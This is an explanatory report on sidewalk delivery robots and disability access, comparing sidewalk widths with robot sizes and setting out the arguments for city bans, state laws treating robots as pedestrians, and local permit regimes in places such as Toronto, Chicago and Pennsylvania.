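# Sidewalk delivery robots, accessibility law, and who bears the cost when robots fail to yield

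## Delivery robots and the sidewalk space disabled people need

A delivery robot is a small, slow electric vehicle that carries food, groceries or parcels along sidewalks and over crosswalks, usually from a restaurant or shop to a nearby customer. US law usually calls it a personal delivery device, or PDD. Since 2019, fleets have spread from university campuses to ordinary city streets, where most people who encounter a robot are not its customers. Some of them use a wheelchair, a walker or a white cane, and some have found a robot stopped in the only space where they could pass. States and cities disagree about how to respond. Much of the disagreement concerns how little room many sidewalks have, and who should yield when a person and a robot cannot both fit.

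### How a delivery robot works

Delivery robots vary considerably in size. In *Co-designing Accessible Public Robots*, Han, Li and colleagues (2024) asked people with mobility disabilities to compare two of them. Starship's robot measures about 22 by 22 by 27 inches, roughly the size of a picnic cooler, while FedEx's Roxo measures about 58 by 28 by 36 inches. Most delivery robots travel at around the pace of a brisk walk, but legal limits can be much higher. Han and colleagues note that Pennsylvania allows robots to weigh 500 pounds unloaded and travel at 12 miles per hour, about four times as fast as a person on foot.

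The robot's software uses cameras, and often lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), to detect what lies ahead, and it gets its route from a stored map. The operator, meaning the company that runs the fleet, has to make that map first. *Self-driving delivery robots begin exploring the sidewalks of Arlington* (Egitto, 2026) describes how Avride sent out at least one robot to map a two-mile radius in Arlington, Virginia. A robot has no arm, so it cannot press the button at a crossing. Fisher (2026) followed a delivery near Los Angeles for *Glendale takes steps to regulate delivery robots as fleet expands*, and the robot displayed a message asking passers-by to press the button.

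Software handles the routine stretches. When it cannot find a safe move, it hands control to a remote operator, who watches or drives the robot through its cameras. Rojas (2026), in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*, reports that these interventions cluster at crosswalks, construction zones and sudden obstacles. The title figure comes from Woowa Brothers, which runs the Korean delivery service Baemin. After two years of commercial service, its robots in Seoul covered 99.2 percent of their distance without human help, and interventions per delivery had fallen to about an eighth of the original number. One person there now supervises more than 20 robots, up from a limit of two or three at the start.

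A robot that travels 99.2 percent of its distance without help could still need help at a crossing on every one-mile trip, because the remaining 0.8 percent is about 42 feet, roughly the width of a street. The score is based on distance, so a five-minute halt at the foot of a ramp barely changes it. A remote operator watching 20 robots may also have two that need help at once, leaving one to wait wherever it stopped.

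The technology is still changing quickly. In December 2026 the US operator Serve Robotics announced a single learned system, trained to steer from lidar and camera data, to replace its hand-written navigation rules. Rojas reports the company's claim that the early rollout cut interventions by a third and raised speeds in difficult, crowded places by more than half. The higher speeds could help or harm a pedestrian who moves slowly, because a faster robot clears a narrow spot sooner but leaves less time to react.

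### Who runs the robots, and how many there are

Serve Robotics, which split off from Uber in 2021, is one of the larger US operators. In its second-quarter results, the company reported that it had deployed more than 2,000 robots across the country, but that an average of 792 a day performed deliveries between April and June (Serve Robotics, 2026). The daily figure includes indoor robots, because Serve had bought Diligent Robotics, a maker of hospital robots, earlier in the year. Fewer than 800 Serve robots were therefore delivering on sidewalks on an average day that spring. An estimate of encounters (times when a robot and a pedestrian come close enough that one may have to give way) would be far too high if it assumed 2,000 robots.

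The larger number is still the one usually repeated. Newsroom America's *Tesla Opens Cybercab to Private Buyers as Robotics Startups Face Setbacks* (2026) used it in November, when Serve opened its fleet to outside developers and small merchants, who can now order deliveries without going through Uber Eats or DoorDash. Serve has reason to look for new customers, since Uber sold its whole stake in the company in the second quarter, and The American Bazaar's *Uber sells entire stake in Serve Robotics, citing ‘different goals’* (2026) reports that their delivery agreement expires in 2027 with no renewal planned.

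National totals also don't show how unevenly the robots are distributed. In May 2026, Serve Robotics (2026) reported operating in 44 cities across 14 states, a figure that again dates from after the hospital acquisition. Fisher found 500 of its robots in the Los Angeles area that month, across 40 neighborhoods, up from two in 2023. A resident of one of those neighborhoods may meet several robots on one errand, even though people in most American cities have never seen one.

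Coco Robotics, based in Los Angeles, ran roughly 1,000 robots in April 2026 (Gioino, 2026, *Your delivery robot will now offer the blind real-time, on-the-ground eyes*). The robots operated in Los Angeles, Miami, Chicago and Jersey City, and in Helsinki and Turku in Finland.

Avride makes self-driving cars as well as delivery robots, and its totals often mix the two. CFi.CN's *2030城区自动配送或成主流 Avride部署超千台* (2026), a Chinese financial news item from September 2026, put the total at more than 1,000 vehicles, including several hundred delivery robots. The robots operated in Jersey City, Philadelphia, Austin, Dallas and Miami and on more than 25 university campuses. Local numbers can be harder to get. Three months after service began in Arlington, ARLnow asked Avride how many robots it had there, and the company said it had added more but declined to give a figure (*Delivery robots’ presence expands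 in Arlington amid regionwide shift*, 2026).

Avride gained much of its campus business when Starship left college campuses. Starship began robot delivery at George Mason University in Virginia in 2019 and grew to 67 US campuses. In May 2026, it announced that it would turn to grocery delivery in the United States because campuses gave its robots only about seven months of work a year, according to Axios' *A new class of delivery bots heads to campus*. Avride, which had served four campuses the year before, took over 21 of Starship's. Avride's robots now run at George Mason, as Woolsey (2026) reported in August in *New brand of delivery robots takes over George Mason University’s Fairfax campus*.

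At Ohio State University, 125 Avride robots typically make about 1,500 deliveries a day. At Bowling Green State University, also in Ohio, Axios found that the new Avride robots were much larger than the Starship robots they replaced, with room for a stack of five or six large pizzas. Fleet growth depends partly on a new US rule that restricts new foreign-made robots. Avride's robots come from Taiwan and Starship's from Estonia, and a Starship executive told Axios that complying with the rule might make the business unprofitable for everybody.

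### How disabled people use a sidewalk

Someone who walks without difficulty can get around an obstacle by turning sideways, stepping onto the grass, or briefly stepping off the curb. A wheelchair user has almost none of these options, because the chair needs a firm, fairly level surface at least as wide as itself, and more room to turn. Mobility scooters are often longer than wheelchairs and have a wider turning arc, so on a narrow sidewalk the only way out may be to reverse. People with walkers can sometimes manage a curb, but they have to lift the frame and keep their balance as they step down, and many cannot do this safely.

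Blind people face a different difficulty. A person using a white cane learns of an obstacle when the cane touches it, a step or two before reaching it. Many follow an edge, such as a wall or the border of the grass, to walk straight. A guide dog steers its handler around obstacles, but the two need room to walk side by side. People can learn where fixed objects are along a familiar route, but they cannot do this with objects that move or turn up in a new place each day. The developer of BlindSquare, a navigation app for blind people, told Gioino that badly parked e-scooters make some blind people afraid to use sidewalks at all. Delivery robots raise a similar worry. In a study by Bhat and Zhao, cited by Han and colleagues, people with visual impairments called service robots "unfamiliar moving obstacles" and complained that they could not predict what the robots would do.

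For anyone on wheels, the tightest point is usually the curb ramp, the short slope from sidewalk to street. If a ramp is blocked, a pedestrian can step off the curb beside it, but a wheelchair user has to wait or go back to another ramp, which may be at the far end of the block. Some places have no other ramp. Gioino describes part of Venice, in Los Angeles, where 14-inch curbs and missing ramps leave stretches of sidewalk as "islands" that wheelchair users cannot reach. A blocked ramp is worse for someone already crossing, who has to wait in the road. Han and colleagues recount the case of a wheelchair user, herself a researcher on sidewalk robots, who met a robot stopped on a curb ramp and could not get safely across. The company briefly withdrew its robots. When she described the incident online, some people accused her of whining, since no car had hit her.

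Delivery robots run on wheels, as wheelchairs do, so they conflict more sharply with wheelchair users than with pedestrians in general. Han and colleagues observe that the robots have much the same trouble with sidewalks as people with mobility disabilities do. Both need ramps and the smooth part of the pavement. The researchers showed video and pictures of the robots to 15 people with mobility disabilities and interviewed them. The interviewees felt that they would have to compete with robots for space. Fifteen interviews cannot show how common that feeling is, but the shared need for ramps and smooth pavement gives it some support.

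### Widths, passing spaces and a worked example

Two sets of federal measurements are relevant to how much room there should be on a sidewalk. Both use clear width, the unobstructed width left for a pedestrian to pass.

The 2010 ADA Standards, issued under the Americans with Disabilities Act and reproduced online in Corada's *2010 ADA Standards for Accessible Design Pocket Guide*, require a walking surface to have a clear width of at least 36 inches. The width may shrink to 32 inches for a length of no more than 24 inches, as at a doorway or a pole. Two people in wheelchairs cannot pass each other in 36 inches, so a route narrower than 60 inches must have passing spaces at least every 200 feet. Each passing space must be either a 60-by-60-inch square or a T-shaped junction of two paths with enough depth in each arm.

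The second set covers streets and sidewalks specifically and comes from the U.S. Access Board, the federal agency that writes accessibility guidelines. The Board has issued these guidelines in a final rule, but they bind only where an enforcing agency adopts them. The widths given here come from the earlier proposal. Corada's *Proposed Accessibility Guidelines for Pedestrian Facilities in the Public Right-of-Way* shows a continuous clear width of 48 inches, excluding the curb, and 60 inches on medians and refuge islands. Passing spaces are again 60 inches square and at most 200 feet apart wherever the path is narrower than 60 inches. Only part of a wide sidewalk's width has to meet the technical requirements.

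Suppose a robot 24 inches wide meets a wheelchair 30 inches wide, so that together they take up 54 inches. They cannot pass each other on a 48-inch path, however well the robot steers, but a 60-inch path leaves 6 inches to spare.

Those 6 inches are a small margin. An appendix to the older standards, which Corada's *1991 ADA Standards for Accessible Design* reproduces, allows a walking adult 3 inches on either side, 2 for sway and 1 to clear nearby objects. If a wheelchair user gets the same allowance, the chair needs 36 inches and the robot fills the rest of the path, with no margin of its own. A robot 28 inches wide, like the Roxo, would leave 2 inches in all instead of 6.

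A robot that has stopped poses a slightly different problem, because where it stops counts for as much as how wide it is.

| Clear width of path | Room beside a 24-inch robot at the edge | Room on each side of the robot in the middle | Can a 30-inch wheelchair get by? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 inches | 12 inches | 6 inches | No |
| 48 inches | 24 inches | 12 inches | No |
| 60 inches | 36 inches | 18 inches | Only if the robot is at the edge |
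| 96 inches | 72 inches | 36 inches | Yes |

A sidewalk must be at least eight feet wide for a robot in the middle to leave the Standards' 36 inches on each side. Street furniture, café tables and trash cans reduce the clear width, so a sidewalk that looks wide enough on a plan may have much less room in practice.

If a robot and a wheelchair user meet on a path too narrow for passing, halfway between passing spaces 200 feet apart, one of them must reverse 100 feet. The robot can yield there only by backing up, but a robot that is uncertain or faulty defaults to a fail-safe stop, which means it halts where it is.

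### Failing to yield, and three ways to govern it

People share sidewalks by following rules. A few are in statutes, but most are habits, such as keeping to one side, not stopping in doorways, and letting the person with less room to maneuver go first. A norm failure is a robot's breach of any of these rules, whether or not it touches anyone. Examples include following too closely behind a slow walker and pushing into a gap a pedestrian was about to use. A right-of-way failure is a norm failure in which a robot does not yield, or stands where a person needs to pass. The robot on the curb ramp is a clear example, and it would not appear in a count of collisions. "Right-of-way" here means priority, except in the title of the Access Board's guidelines, where it has the other meaning planners use, the public land that a street occupies.

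Views on how to govern delivery robots fall into three broad positions. Some people would keep them off sidewalks, arguing that the space is scarce and belongs to people on foot and in wheelchairs. Others would have a uniform state law treat the robots like pedestrians and preempt city rules (override or forbid them), so that operators do not face different rules in every town. Still others would have each city admit robots by permit, set the conditions, and revoke the permits of operators that violate them.

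## The case for keeping robots off sidewalks

The fullest case for a ban is the AODA Alliance's *Don't Allow Robots on Public Sidewalks* (2021), a brief to Ontario's transport ministry. The Alliance is a volunteer coalition that presses the Canadian province to carry out its accessibility law, the Accessibility for Ontarians with Disabilities Act (AODA). The Act required Ontario to become accessible by 2025, but a government-appointed review in 2019 found the province well behind schedule. The Alliance argues that allowing robots would add a new barrier when the government was already late in removing the old ones.

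### Scarce space and a barrier that moves

The Alliance argues that the public paid for sidewalks so that pedestrians could travel safely, and that powered vehicles already have the roads. Many sidewalks are already hard to use because of clutter and missing curb ramps. In 2019 Ontario let cities allow e-scooters, over the objections of disability groups. During the pandemic, cities let restaurants put tables on the sidewalk, which forced some disabled people into traffic.

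The Alliance objected to the tables because cities had not required restaurants to leave an accessible way around them, so it seems willing to accept some private use of the sidewalk under conditions. It rejects robots outright because it thinks no condition will work for an obstacle that moves. The Alliance says disabled people cannot plan around a robot "short of simply staying home." Someone with poor balance could fall if a robot lightly brushed against them, and an older person who has just lost their sight would have to learn to cope with another hazard.

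The brief describes only one robot incident in any detail, Emily Ackerman's encounter with a blocked curb ramp in Pittsburgh, which Han and colleagues also recount. One case shows that the danger is real but not how common it is. The Alliance relies mostly on e-scooters for evidence that rules fail in practice. The comparison is imperfect because thousands of riders decide where to leave scooters, while a single company controls every robot in its fleet and can change how all of them behave.

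### Why the Alliance rejects rules short of a ban

Ontario had proposed a ten-year pilot that each city could join or decline. Robots could be up to 74 centimeters (29 inches) wide and travel at up to 10 kilometers per hour (about 6 miles per hour) among pedestrians. They would have to yield, make a sound, display a name and a device number, and carry $5 million in liability insurance. A person overseeing the robot would have to be able to pull it to one side and stop it safely without blocking the way.

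A robot of that size could not meet the last condition on many sidewalks. Even at the very edge of a 60-inch path, it would leave 31 inches, less than the 36 inches the US standards require. On a 48-inch path it would leave 19 inches, too narrow for any wheelchair.

The Alliance found each of the other safeguards inadequate. Pedestrians cannot tell whether a remote operator is paying attention, sober, or steering several robots at once. The operator also has less at stake than a driver, who could be hurt in a crash. A speed limit does nothing about a stopped robot, and a limit low enough to be safe would probably make the robots too slow to be worth using. Sound would help a little, but it would have to be continuous, audible over traffic and the same on every robot. A blind person hit by a robot could not read the company name on its side.

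The point about stopped robots is hard to answer. The points about enforcement are weaker, because they assume that police and passers-by do all the checking. If the law gave city inspectors access to the company's logs, they could find out how many robots each remote operator was watching. But staffing has changed as the Alliance feared. It wanted each remote operator to watch at most one robot, and the Seoul service now assigns more than 20 to one person.

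The Alliance also objects to letting each city decide. Its volunteers had fought e-scooters city by city against well-funded lobbyists, winning in Toronto and losing in Ottawa. It asked instead for a ban by the provincial legislature that would let police or members of the public seize and dispose of a robot. Operators who want a uniform state law also object to arguing the question in every town, but they want the law to allow the robots.

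### The argument from consent

The brief calls it "wrong to experiment on non-consenting members of the public." In a pilot, the company sends out its robots to find out what goes wrong, people report problems, and engineers fix the software. But people can report a blocked ramp only after a robot has blocked someone. The Alliance adds that reporting is unpaid work that nobody agreed to do, and that many people will not know they can complain or to whom.

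Taken literally, this argument would also rule out new bus lanes and learner drivers, since nobody asks each pedestrian to consent to those, and cities often change a street and then watch what happens. A narrower version, about who gains and who bears the risk, is more persuasive. Hoodline's *Chicago Alderman Blocks Delivery Robot Expansion After Backlash* (2026) notes that Chicago customers who dislike the robots can opt out of robot delivery in the app they order from, but a wheelchair user passing the restaurant can't opt out of encountering one. Most pedestrians can step around a stopped robot, so most of the burden falls on the few who can't, and a majority vote in favor of a pilot is little evidence that those few accept it. The views of disabled people's own representatives therefore matter a great deal, and in Toronto those representatives were opposed.

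### Toronto's ban

Tiny Mile began delivering food in Toronto in September 2020 with small pink robots named Geoffrey. People steered them from an office at up to 6 kilometers per hour, according to *Toronto city council votes to ban pavement robots* (Carey, 2021). Because the first robots the city removed from its sidewalks had human drivers, the objection to them did not depend on distrust of self-driving software.

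The ban began with the Toronto Accessibility Advisory Committee, a body of residents and councillors. One of its concerns was that stopped or stalled robots would impede people with low mobility or vision (Global News, *Toronto committee pushes to ban robots from sidewalks, bike paths*). The city's infrastructure committee approved the proposal, which carried a $150 fine. *Toronto considers banning sidewalk robots* (Wessling, 2021) reports that Tiny Mile then voluntarily took its robots off the streets and offered to show its safety features to the accessibility community. The council still voted for the ban on December 17, 2021.

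The ban covers "micro-utility devices," a category much broader than delivery robots. The category includes any powered device that is automated or remotely controlled and carries goods or does a task, such as clearing snow. It excludes devices that carry passengers, so the ban does not apply to powered wheelchairs.

The council adopted the ban as a temporary measure, to last until the province released the details of its pilot and the council decided whether to take part, according to a 2022 City of Toronto staff presentation. It has lasted much longer than a pause for study would suggest. The City of Toronto's *Chapter 886, Footpaths, Pedestrian Ways, Bicycle Paths, Bicycle Lanes and Cycle Tracks* (2025), current to July 2025, still contained the clause that keeps the devices out of cycle tracks. The council added that clause on the day it voted for the sidewalk ban, so the sidewalk ban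 very probably still stands.

In the meantime, Toronto tried to learn about the robots. In April 2022 the city invited six companies, including Tiny Mile, to demonstrate devices on the grounds of Exhibition Place, a large city-owned site where the provincial traffic law does not apply. This kept the trial off ordinary sidewalks, which partly answers the objection about consent. But each company demonstrated its device in half-day sessions, and the city did not score the results. The city could learn from these sessions whether a robot stops for a person, but very little about how often one would block a ramp in a year of deliveries.

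Other cities have restricted the robots too. San Francisco banned them from most sidewalks in December 2017, and Wessling notes that no company operated there until the city issued its first testing permit in 2019. Knoxville, Tennessee, adopted a ban in 2024. In November 2026, a motion to rescind Vancouver's work on a food delivery pilot went to a council committee. *Restoring Vancouver’s Leadership as an Inclusive, Compassionate and Resilient City* (Maloney, 2026) gave three reasons: the robots privatize public space, create accessibility barriers and affect local jobs. The concern about jobs is separate from the other two and would remain even if every robot yielded perfectly.

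### Chicago's pilot and the campaign to pause it

Chicago first allowed the robots on a trial basis, and the dispute there has grown along with the fleets. Mayor Lori Lightfoot introduced the pilot ordinance in July 2022. According to the City of Chicago's *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Introduced to City Council* (2022), only companies with a two-year permit could operate robots, and only in zones set by the permit rules. A working group had concluded that a "small-scale" pilot would keep Chicago competitive with other large cities. The transportation commissioner, Gia Biagi, wanted to know whether the robots could "safely replace vehicle trips without inconveniencing other sidewalk users."

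The council approved the program that year, but Coco did not start until December 2024, in the West Loop and Fulton Market. Serve followed in September 2025 with a delivery area covering 14 neighborhoods. Resident Josh Robertson then started a petition for a pause. By December 8, 2025, it had gathered more than 2,350 signatures and several hundred incident reports, according to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots*.

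The petition asks for less than the AODA Alliance did. The pause would last until the city released its findings on safety and ADA compliance, held a public hearing and set clear rules, so someone could sign it and still welcome the robots later. The city responded that two departments were assessing the pilot's benefits and risks and monitoring its effects on safety, mobility and sidewalk use. Hoodline reports that companies must file injury reports. But a robot that strands a wheelchair user for five minutes may not injure anyone, so injury reports alone are not enough to answer Biagi's question.

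Several aldermen asked residents for their views. In the 1st Ward, Daniel La Spata held an online meeting on February 2, 2026, and then ran a survey. Roughly 83 percent of respondents strongly disagreed with expanding robot operations. He then refused any expansion in the ward but let Coco keep the limited area it already served. About 100 robots were operating across the city at the time.

People with strong opinions are the most likely to answer a ward survey, particularly just after a meeting on the subject, so the true share of opponents could be well below 83 percent. The question was also about expansion, and some respondents may have been content with the robots already there. Bill Conway, whose ward was the original testing ground, told Axios he had received only "a handful of questions from residents" since the launch, some about crowding. Disabled residents are a minority of the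 people who might write in, so the robots could affect them badly in either ward without changing the totals much.

On August 31, 2026, a woman running in Lincoln Park filmed a group of Coco robots filling the sidewalk. The company blamed a deployment error that rerouted several robots at once as they left their station, according to ABC7 New York's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). Central control allows a company to correct a whole fleet with one change, but it also means that one mistake can send several robots to the same stretch of sidewalk.

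Data collection has also raised the question of consent. Two class actions accuse Coco and Serve of illegally collecting biometric information, or body measurements that can identify a person (CBS News, *Chicago lawsuits accuse robot delivery companies Coco and Serve*, 2026).

Serve still expanded in December 2026 to Greater Grand Crossing, Chatham and West Chesterfield on the South Side, an area with more than 48,000 residents, according to CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* (2026). The pilot ends after May 2027 unless the council acts, so opponents could win if the council does nothing. The companies have until then to sign up customers and restaurants who would ask for a renewal.

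### What a ban gives up, and what would weaken the case for one

The best argument against a ban is that robots could replace cars, which can kill pedestrians, whereas a small robot at walking pace more often delays them. Serve told Axios that its robots help replace the two-ton cars that handle about 90 percent of last-mile deliveries. If robots took enough cars off the road, a ban could leave disabled pedestrians in more danger overall, even though robots would no longer block ramps.

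The 90 percent figure covers deliveries in general, so it doesn't measure the share of robot trips that would otherwise have gone by car. Robots make short trips, which a courier may well have made on foot or by bicycle.

A second reply is that a ban prevents a city from learning. Tiny Mile's chief executive, Ignacio Tartavull, complained that Toronto had decided without any research. The Economic Developers Council of Ontario's *Public Mobile Robots* argues that pilots would give cities useful data. Some residents also felt a loss, and 2,365 people signed *Stop Toronto City Hall from Banning Innovation*, a petition whose author expected robots to make delivery and accessibility cheaper and more convenient.

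On the day of the Toronto vote, the AODA Alliance answered the charge that it opposes innovation. In *Important Victory! Toronto City Council Today Banned Robots from Sidewalks* (2021), its chair, David Lepofsky, said that disabled people innovate every day and object only to innovations that endanger people. The ban left everyone free to use robots on private property. That is a fair answer to the general charge but a weaker one to the complaint about data, because closed sites don't have the crowds, garbage bins and broken pavement that cause trouble on a real street.

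The case for a ban would weaken most if an independent count of blockages per thousand encounters showed that robots rarely block people who use wheelchairs or canes, and only for seconds when they do. It would then be hard to claim that robots make routes unusable. Good evidence that most robot trips replace car trips would also make the case much weaker. So would a closed-course test that reliably predicted how robots behave on the street, because a city could then find most failures before any pedestrian encountered them. If disability organizations endorsed a pilot after seeing the results, the argument from consent would be much weaker too.

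Limited space is a strong reason to ban robots from sidewalks with four feet of clear width, but a weak one where the clear width is eight feet.

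## The case for treating robots as pedestrians under state law

A ban on delivery robots would leave deliveries in much of the United States to cars, and operators begin their case with this point. In August 2026, when Culver City, California, was deciding on a pilot, Jonas Pierce of Coco told the council that the company's founders saw no sense in using "a two-ton car to deliver a one-pound burrito less than a mile." Pierce also promised less traffic and lower emissions, as Martin-Straw (2026) reports in *City Approves Pilot Program for Delivery Robots*, and the council voted for the pilot.

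Supporters of state legislation also argue that a company should face one set of rules across a state, and that ordinary negligence law can handle the rare injury. Several legislatures have responded with laws that treat robots roughly like pedestrians on the sidewalk.

### Replacing car trips

azbikelaw's *Doordash Dot and Polar Labs’ Personal Delivery Device*, from an Arizona site on cycling law, judges the robots a net positive because they are much less likely than cars to injure anyone seriously.

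How much robots help depends on how many of their deliveries would otherwise have been made by car. Suppose a car delivery causes an average harm c, a robot delivery causes an average harm r, and a share s of robot deliveries replaces car deliveries. Leaving aside couriers on foot or bicycles, robots reduce total harm if s × c is greater than r. For example, if a car delivery were 50 times as likely as a robot delivery to cause a serious injury, robots would reduce serious injuries if more than one in 50 robot deliveries replaced a car delivery.

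Replacing delivery drivers with robots could make blocked sidewalks more common. Drivers sometimes park across a curb ramp, but a robot spends nearly its whole trip where people walk.

Couriers may make short trips without a car, so short robot deliveries are probably less likely to replace car trips, and Coco and Serve told Culver City that they focus on deliveries under 1.5 miles. The argument is strongest in spread-out suburbs, where most couriers drive, and weakest in dense neighborhoods, where sidewalks are busiest. It is also stronger for light robots. A 120-pound robot, about the most that Washington State allows, weighs about one thirty-third as much as a two-ton car, while a robot at Pennsylvania's limit weighs about a seventh as much.

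### One state rule and ordinary negligence law

City rules are a burden where cities border each other. Robots were already running in Los Angeles, Santa Monica and West Hollywood when Culver City voted, and even a short delivery there can cross a city line. Software can easily apply a different speed limit in each city, but separate permits, fees and council hearings are harder to automate, and a small company may not be able to afford them in thirty towns.

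States also want to attract the companies. When Arizona's governor signed the state's first robot law in 2018, a spokesman said the governor wanted Arizona to be a place where such machines could operate and be tested, according to Fronteras Desk's *Delivery Robots Will Soon Share Arizona Public Sidewalks*.

Negligence law makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Iowa Code's *Applicable law* (2021) applies it to robots by having injury claims against their operators follow the rules for claims about a pedestrian's conduct. Courts know those rules well and can use them without waiting for a special code. But unlike a pedestrian's mistake, a robot's mistake could be the fault of an engineer, a mechanic or a remote operator. Utah's statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, addresses this by making the company responsible when a malfunction causes a robot to interfere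 unreasonably with pedestrians. Neither law does much when a robot blocks a ramp without injuring anyone.

### What the statutes contain

Virginia passed the first of these laws in 2017, according to FindLaw's *Should Sidewalk Robots Have Legal Rights as Pedestrians?*, and later laws contain much the same provisions.

The legal definition of a delivery robot determines which machines the law covers. Revised Code of Washington's *Personal Delivery Devices* (2019) covers an electric device that mainly carries property on sidewalks and crosswalks, weighs under 120 pounds empty, travels at no more than 6 miles per hour, and has a remote operator to supervise it. The D.C. Code went further for a pilot program, defining a robot as a device capable of identifying pedestrians, including wheelchair users, and yielding to them. A machine that could not recognize wheelchair users would not meet that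 definition, so its operator could not rely on the law.

Weight and speed caps vary widely. The Pennsylvania Department of Transportation's *Apply to Operate a Personal Delivery Device* confirms the limits that made that state's law notorious: 550 pounds without cargo and 12 miles per hour in pedestrian areas. (Han and colleagues incorrectly gave the weight as 500 pounds.) Pennsylvania Consolidated Statutes' *Equipment* (2020) allows robots to be up to 32 inches wide. A robot that wide and a 30-inch wheelchair would take up 62 inches together, so they could not pass side by side in a standard 60-inch passing space.

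Arizona no longer limits the robots' weight. State senators stripped a 200-pound cap and other safeguards from the 2018 bill, then restored them after one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman in Tempe. The Arizona Legislature's *Personal delivery devices* (2020) removed the cap again and raised the sidewalk speed limit from 7 to 12 miles per hour.

| Law | Weight limit, empty | Sidewalk speed limit | Robot must yield to | Local power over sidewalks |
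|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | None | 12 mph | All other traffic, including pedestrians | Lower the speed to 7 mph; ban robots from set zones or hours for safety |
| District of Columbia | Under 90 pounds | 10 mph | "Traffic," which includes pedestrians | The District issues the permits itself |
| Pennsylvania | 550 pounds | 12 mph | Pedestrians and cyclists | Ban robots where they would be a hazard |
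| Washington State | Under 120 pounds | 6 mph | Pedestrians and bicycles | Any local ordinance applies |

The statutes also require an identification plate and, in most states, at least $100,000 of liability insurance. Washington's plate must show the company's name, a number for the robot, and an agent in the state who receives tickets. Pennsylvania's must include a phone number for reporting accidents and violations.

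Penalties tend to be small. Washington treats a robot's violation like a parking ticket, and the fine can't exceed the local parking fine. Companies there have 48 hours to report injuries and larger property damage, but they don't have to report a blocked ramp.

The September 2020 version of the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 1199* (2020) set some serious conditions for delivery robots. It required a new company to keep a person within 30 feet of each robot, usually for the first 90 to 180 days. It also let the public request a company's list of accidents but exempted its number of trips from the public-records law, so outsiders could not work out the accident rate.

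### Which people the robot must yield to

A law that gives robots the rights of pedestrians makes them legally equal to the people they meet, unless another clause gives people priority. *Personal delivery devices*, in the Code of Virginia, has no such clause. It prohibits robots from blocking public rights-of-way, which probably means the physical streets and sidewalks, so a robot standing on a curb ramp would seem to break the law. But if a robot and a wheelchair user meet on a narrow path, the section has no rule for who should back up.

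Under D.C. Code's *Operation of a personal delivery device*, a robot in the District of Columbia has a pedestrian's rights of way except that it must yield to "traffic." D.C. Code's *Definitions* defines "traffic" to include pedestrians, bicyclists and animals, and "pedestrian" to include anyone using a wheelchair. A robot must therefore yield to someone with a white cane as well as to a truck, although in everyday speech "traffic" would cover only the truck. The exception is so broad that it leaves the robot little of a pedestrian's priority. In a crosswalk, for example, the robot must yield to a turning car that would normally have to wait for a person on foot.

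The District's rule for breakdowns is less protective. If a robot fails and no remote operator can take control, it must come to an "off-roadway stop," and its owner must remove it "promptly," though the rule sets no deadline. Stopping off the roadway keeps the robot out of drivers' way but will usually leave it on the sidewalk.

Pennsylvania law used to define a pedestrian as "a natural person afoot," which, read literally, excluded wheelchair users. A 2020 bill expanded the definition to include both delivery robots and people with mobility disabilities who use wheelchairs or similar devices. PennDOT's *Bulletin No. 21-02* (2021) confirms that both additions became law. Another clause requires robots to yield to all pedestrians in pedestrian areas, so, read literally, the law requires two robots that meet to yield to each other.

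The Revised Code of Washington's *Sidewalks, crosswalks* requires drivers to yield to robots on a sidewalk, and robots to yield to pedestrians and bicycles on sidewalks and in crosswalks.

The city code of South Charleston, West Virginia (American Legal Publishing, 2022), gives a robot a pedestrian's rights and duties, but the robot must yield to pedestrians on the sidewalk or crosswalk and must not "unreasonably interfere" with them. The duty not to interfere matters more when a robot has stalled, because a robot that cannot move can hardly yield. However, a company could argue in its defense that a short safety stop is reasonable, even on a ramp.

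### What cities may still decide

Preemption determines whether a city can correct a state rule that does not suit its streets, and Pennsylvania cities mostly cannot. Pennsylvania Consolidated Statutes' *Powers of department* (2025) gives the state transportation department "general and sole regulatory authority," subject to a few local powers. In the text that FindLaw reproduces, a city's only real power over robots on sidewalks is to prohibit them where it finds, after consulting the company, that they would be a hazard. It cannot cap the number of robots or lower the speed limit.

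Pittsburgh had particular reason to want a say because a robot had blocked a wheelchair user's curb ramp there the year before. The city's mobility director, Karina Ricks, said Pittsburgh was still trying to assert "some level of local control," according to Pittsburgh City Paper's *Pennsylvania legalizes autonomous delivery robots, classifies them as pedestrians*.

Other states divide the power differently. Arizona Revised Statutes' *Local authority regulations; peace officers* lets cities limit the robots' hours and zones for public health and safety, although the bill described in an early Arizona State Senate summary, *personal delivery devices* (2020), would have stopped them from doing so. Arizona Revised Statutes' *Areas of operation; speed limits* bars cities from setting a sidewalk speed limit below 7 miles per hour, which is faster than almost anyone walks. The Iowa Code forbids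 local fees and licenses and most local limits on hours. North Carolina General Statutes' *Local regulation* (2020) allows a local government to ban the robots if it finds a ban necessary for safety.

Washington State shows that a state can set uniform rules without preempting local ones. Its law sets the definition, the caps and a yearly registration requirement statewide, but also requires each robot to obey every local ordinance. The City of Auburn used this local authority to require robots to stay at least 50 feet apart in the same crosswalk or on the same side of a road, and to ban them from school zones while children are present. Operators could fairly object that if every city did the same, they would face the patchwork of local rules they wanted to avoid.

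### Who pushed for the laws, and the bills of 2026

Delivery companies such as Amazon and FedEx did most of the lobbying, according to MontCo.Today's *Pennsylvania Passes One of Least Restrictive Autonomous Delivery Robot Laws* (2020). Accessibility advocates, pedestrian advocates and unions such as the Teamsters opposed them. Pennsylvania's vote split mostly by party, with Republicans in favor, and the bill became law without the governor's signature. Northwest News Network's *Delivery robots are now cleared to drive on Washington sidewalks* reports that a delivery robot carried Washington State's bill into the governor's office for signing, and that a Starship representative was there to explain the machine to the governor's staff. Serve has since registered a lobbyist to promote regulation for "low-emissions" robots, according to the Investigative Journalism Foundation.

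The laws spread partly by copying. South Charleston took its rules from West Virginia Code's *Rules for personal delivery devices and mobile carriers*, which defines hazardous materials by citing "RSA 259:40," a section of New Hampshire's statutes. New Hampshire Revised Statutes' *Special Rules for Personal Delivery Devices and Mobile Carriers* uses nearly the same sentences, so West Virginia's drafters must have worked from New Hampshire's text or a common template. However, New Hampshire lets cities impose reasonable restrictions, while West Virginia forbids them to limit hours or zones.

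In 2026, legislators were still debating local control. The Louisiana Legislature (2026) replaced local governments' power to prohibit robots with a power to regulate them, effective May 29. Tennessee's original bill would also have ended local bans, but the Senate amended it to keep them, and it became law in March. The amendment also barred robots from crosswalks unless they are programmed to identify and use a crosswalk safely (LegiList, *SB 1625*, 2026).

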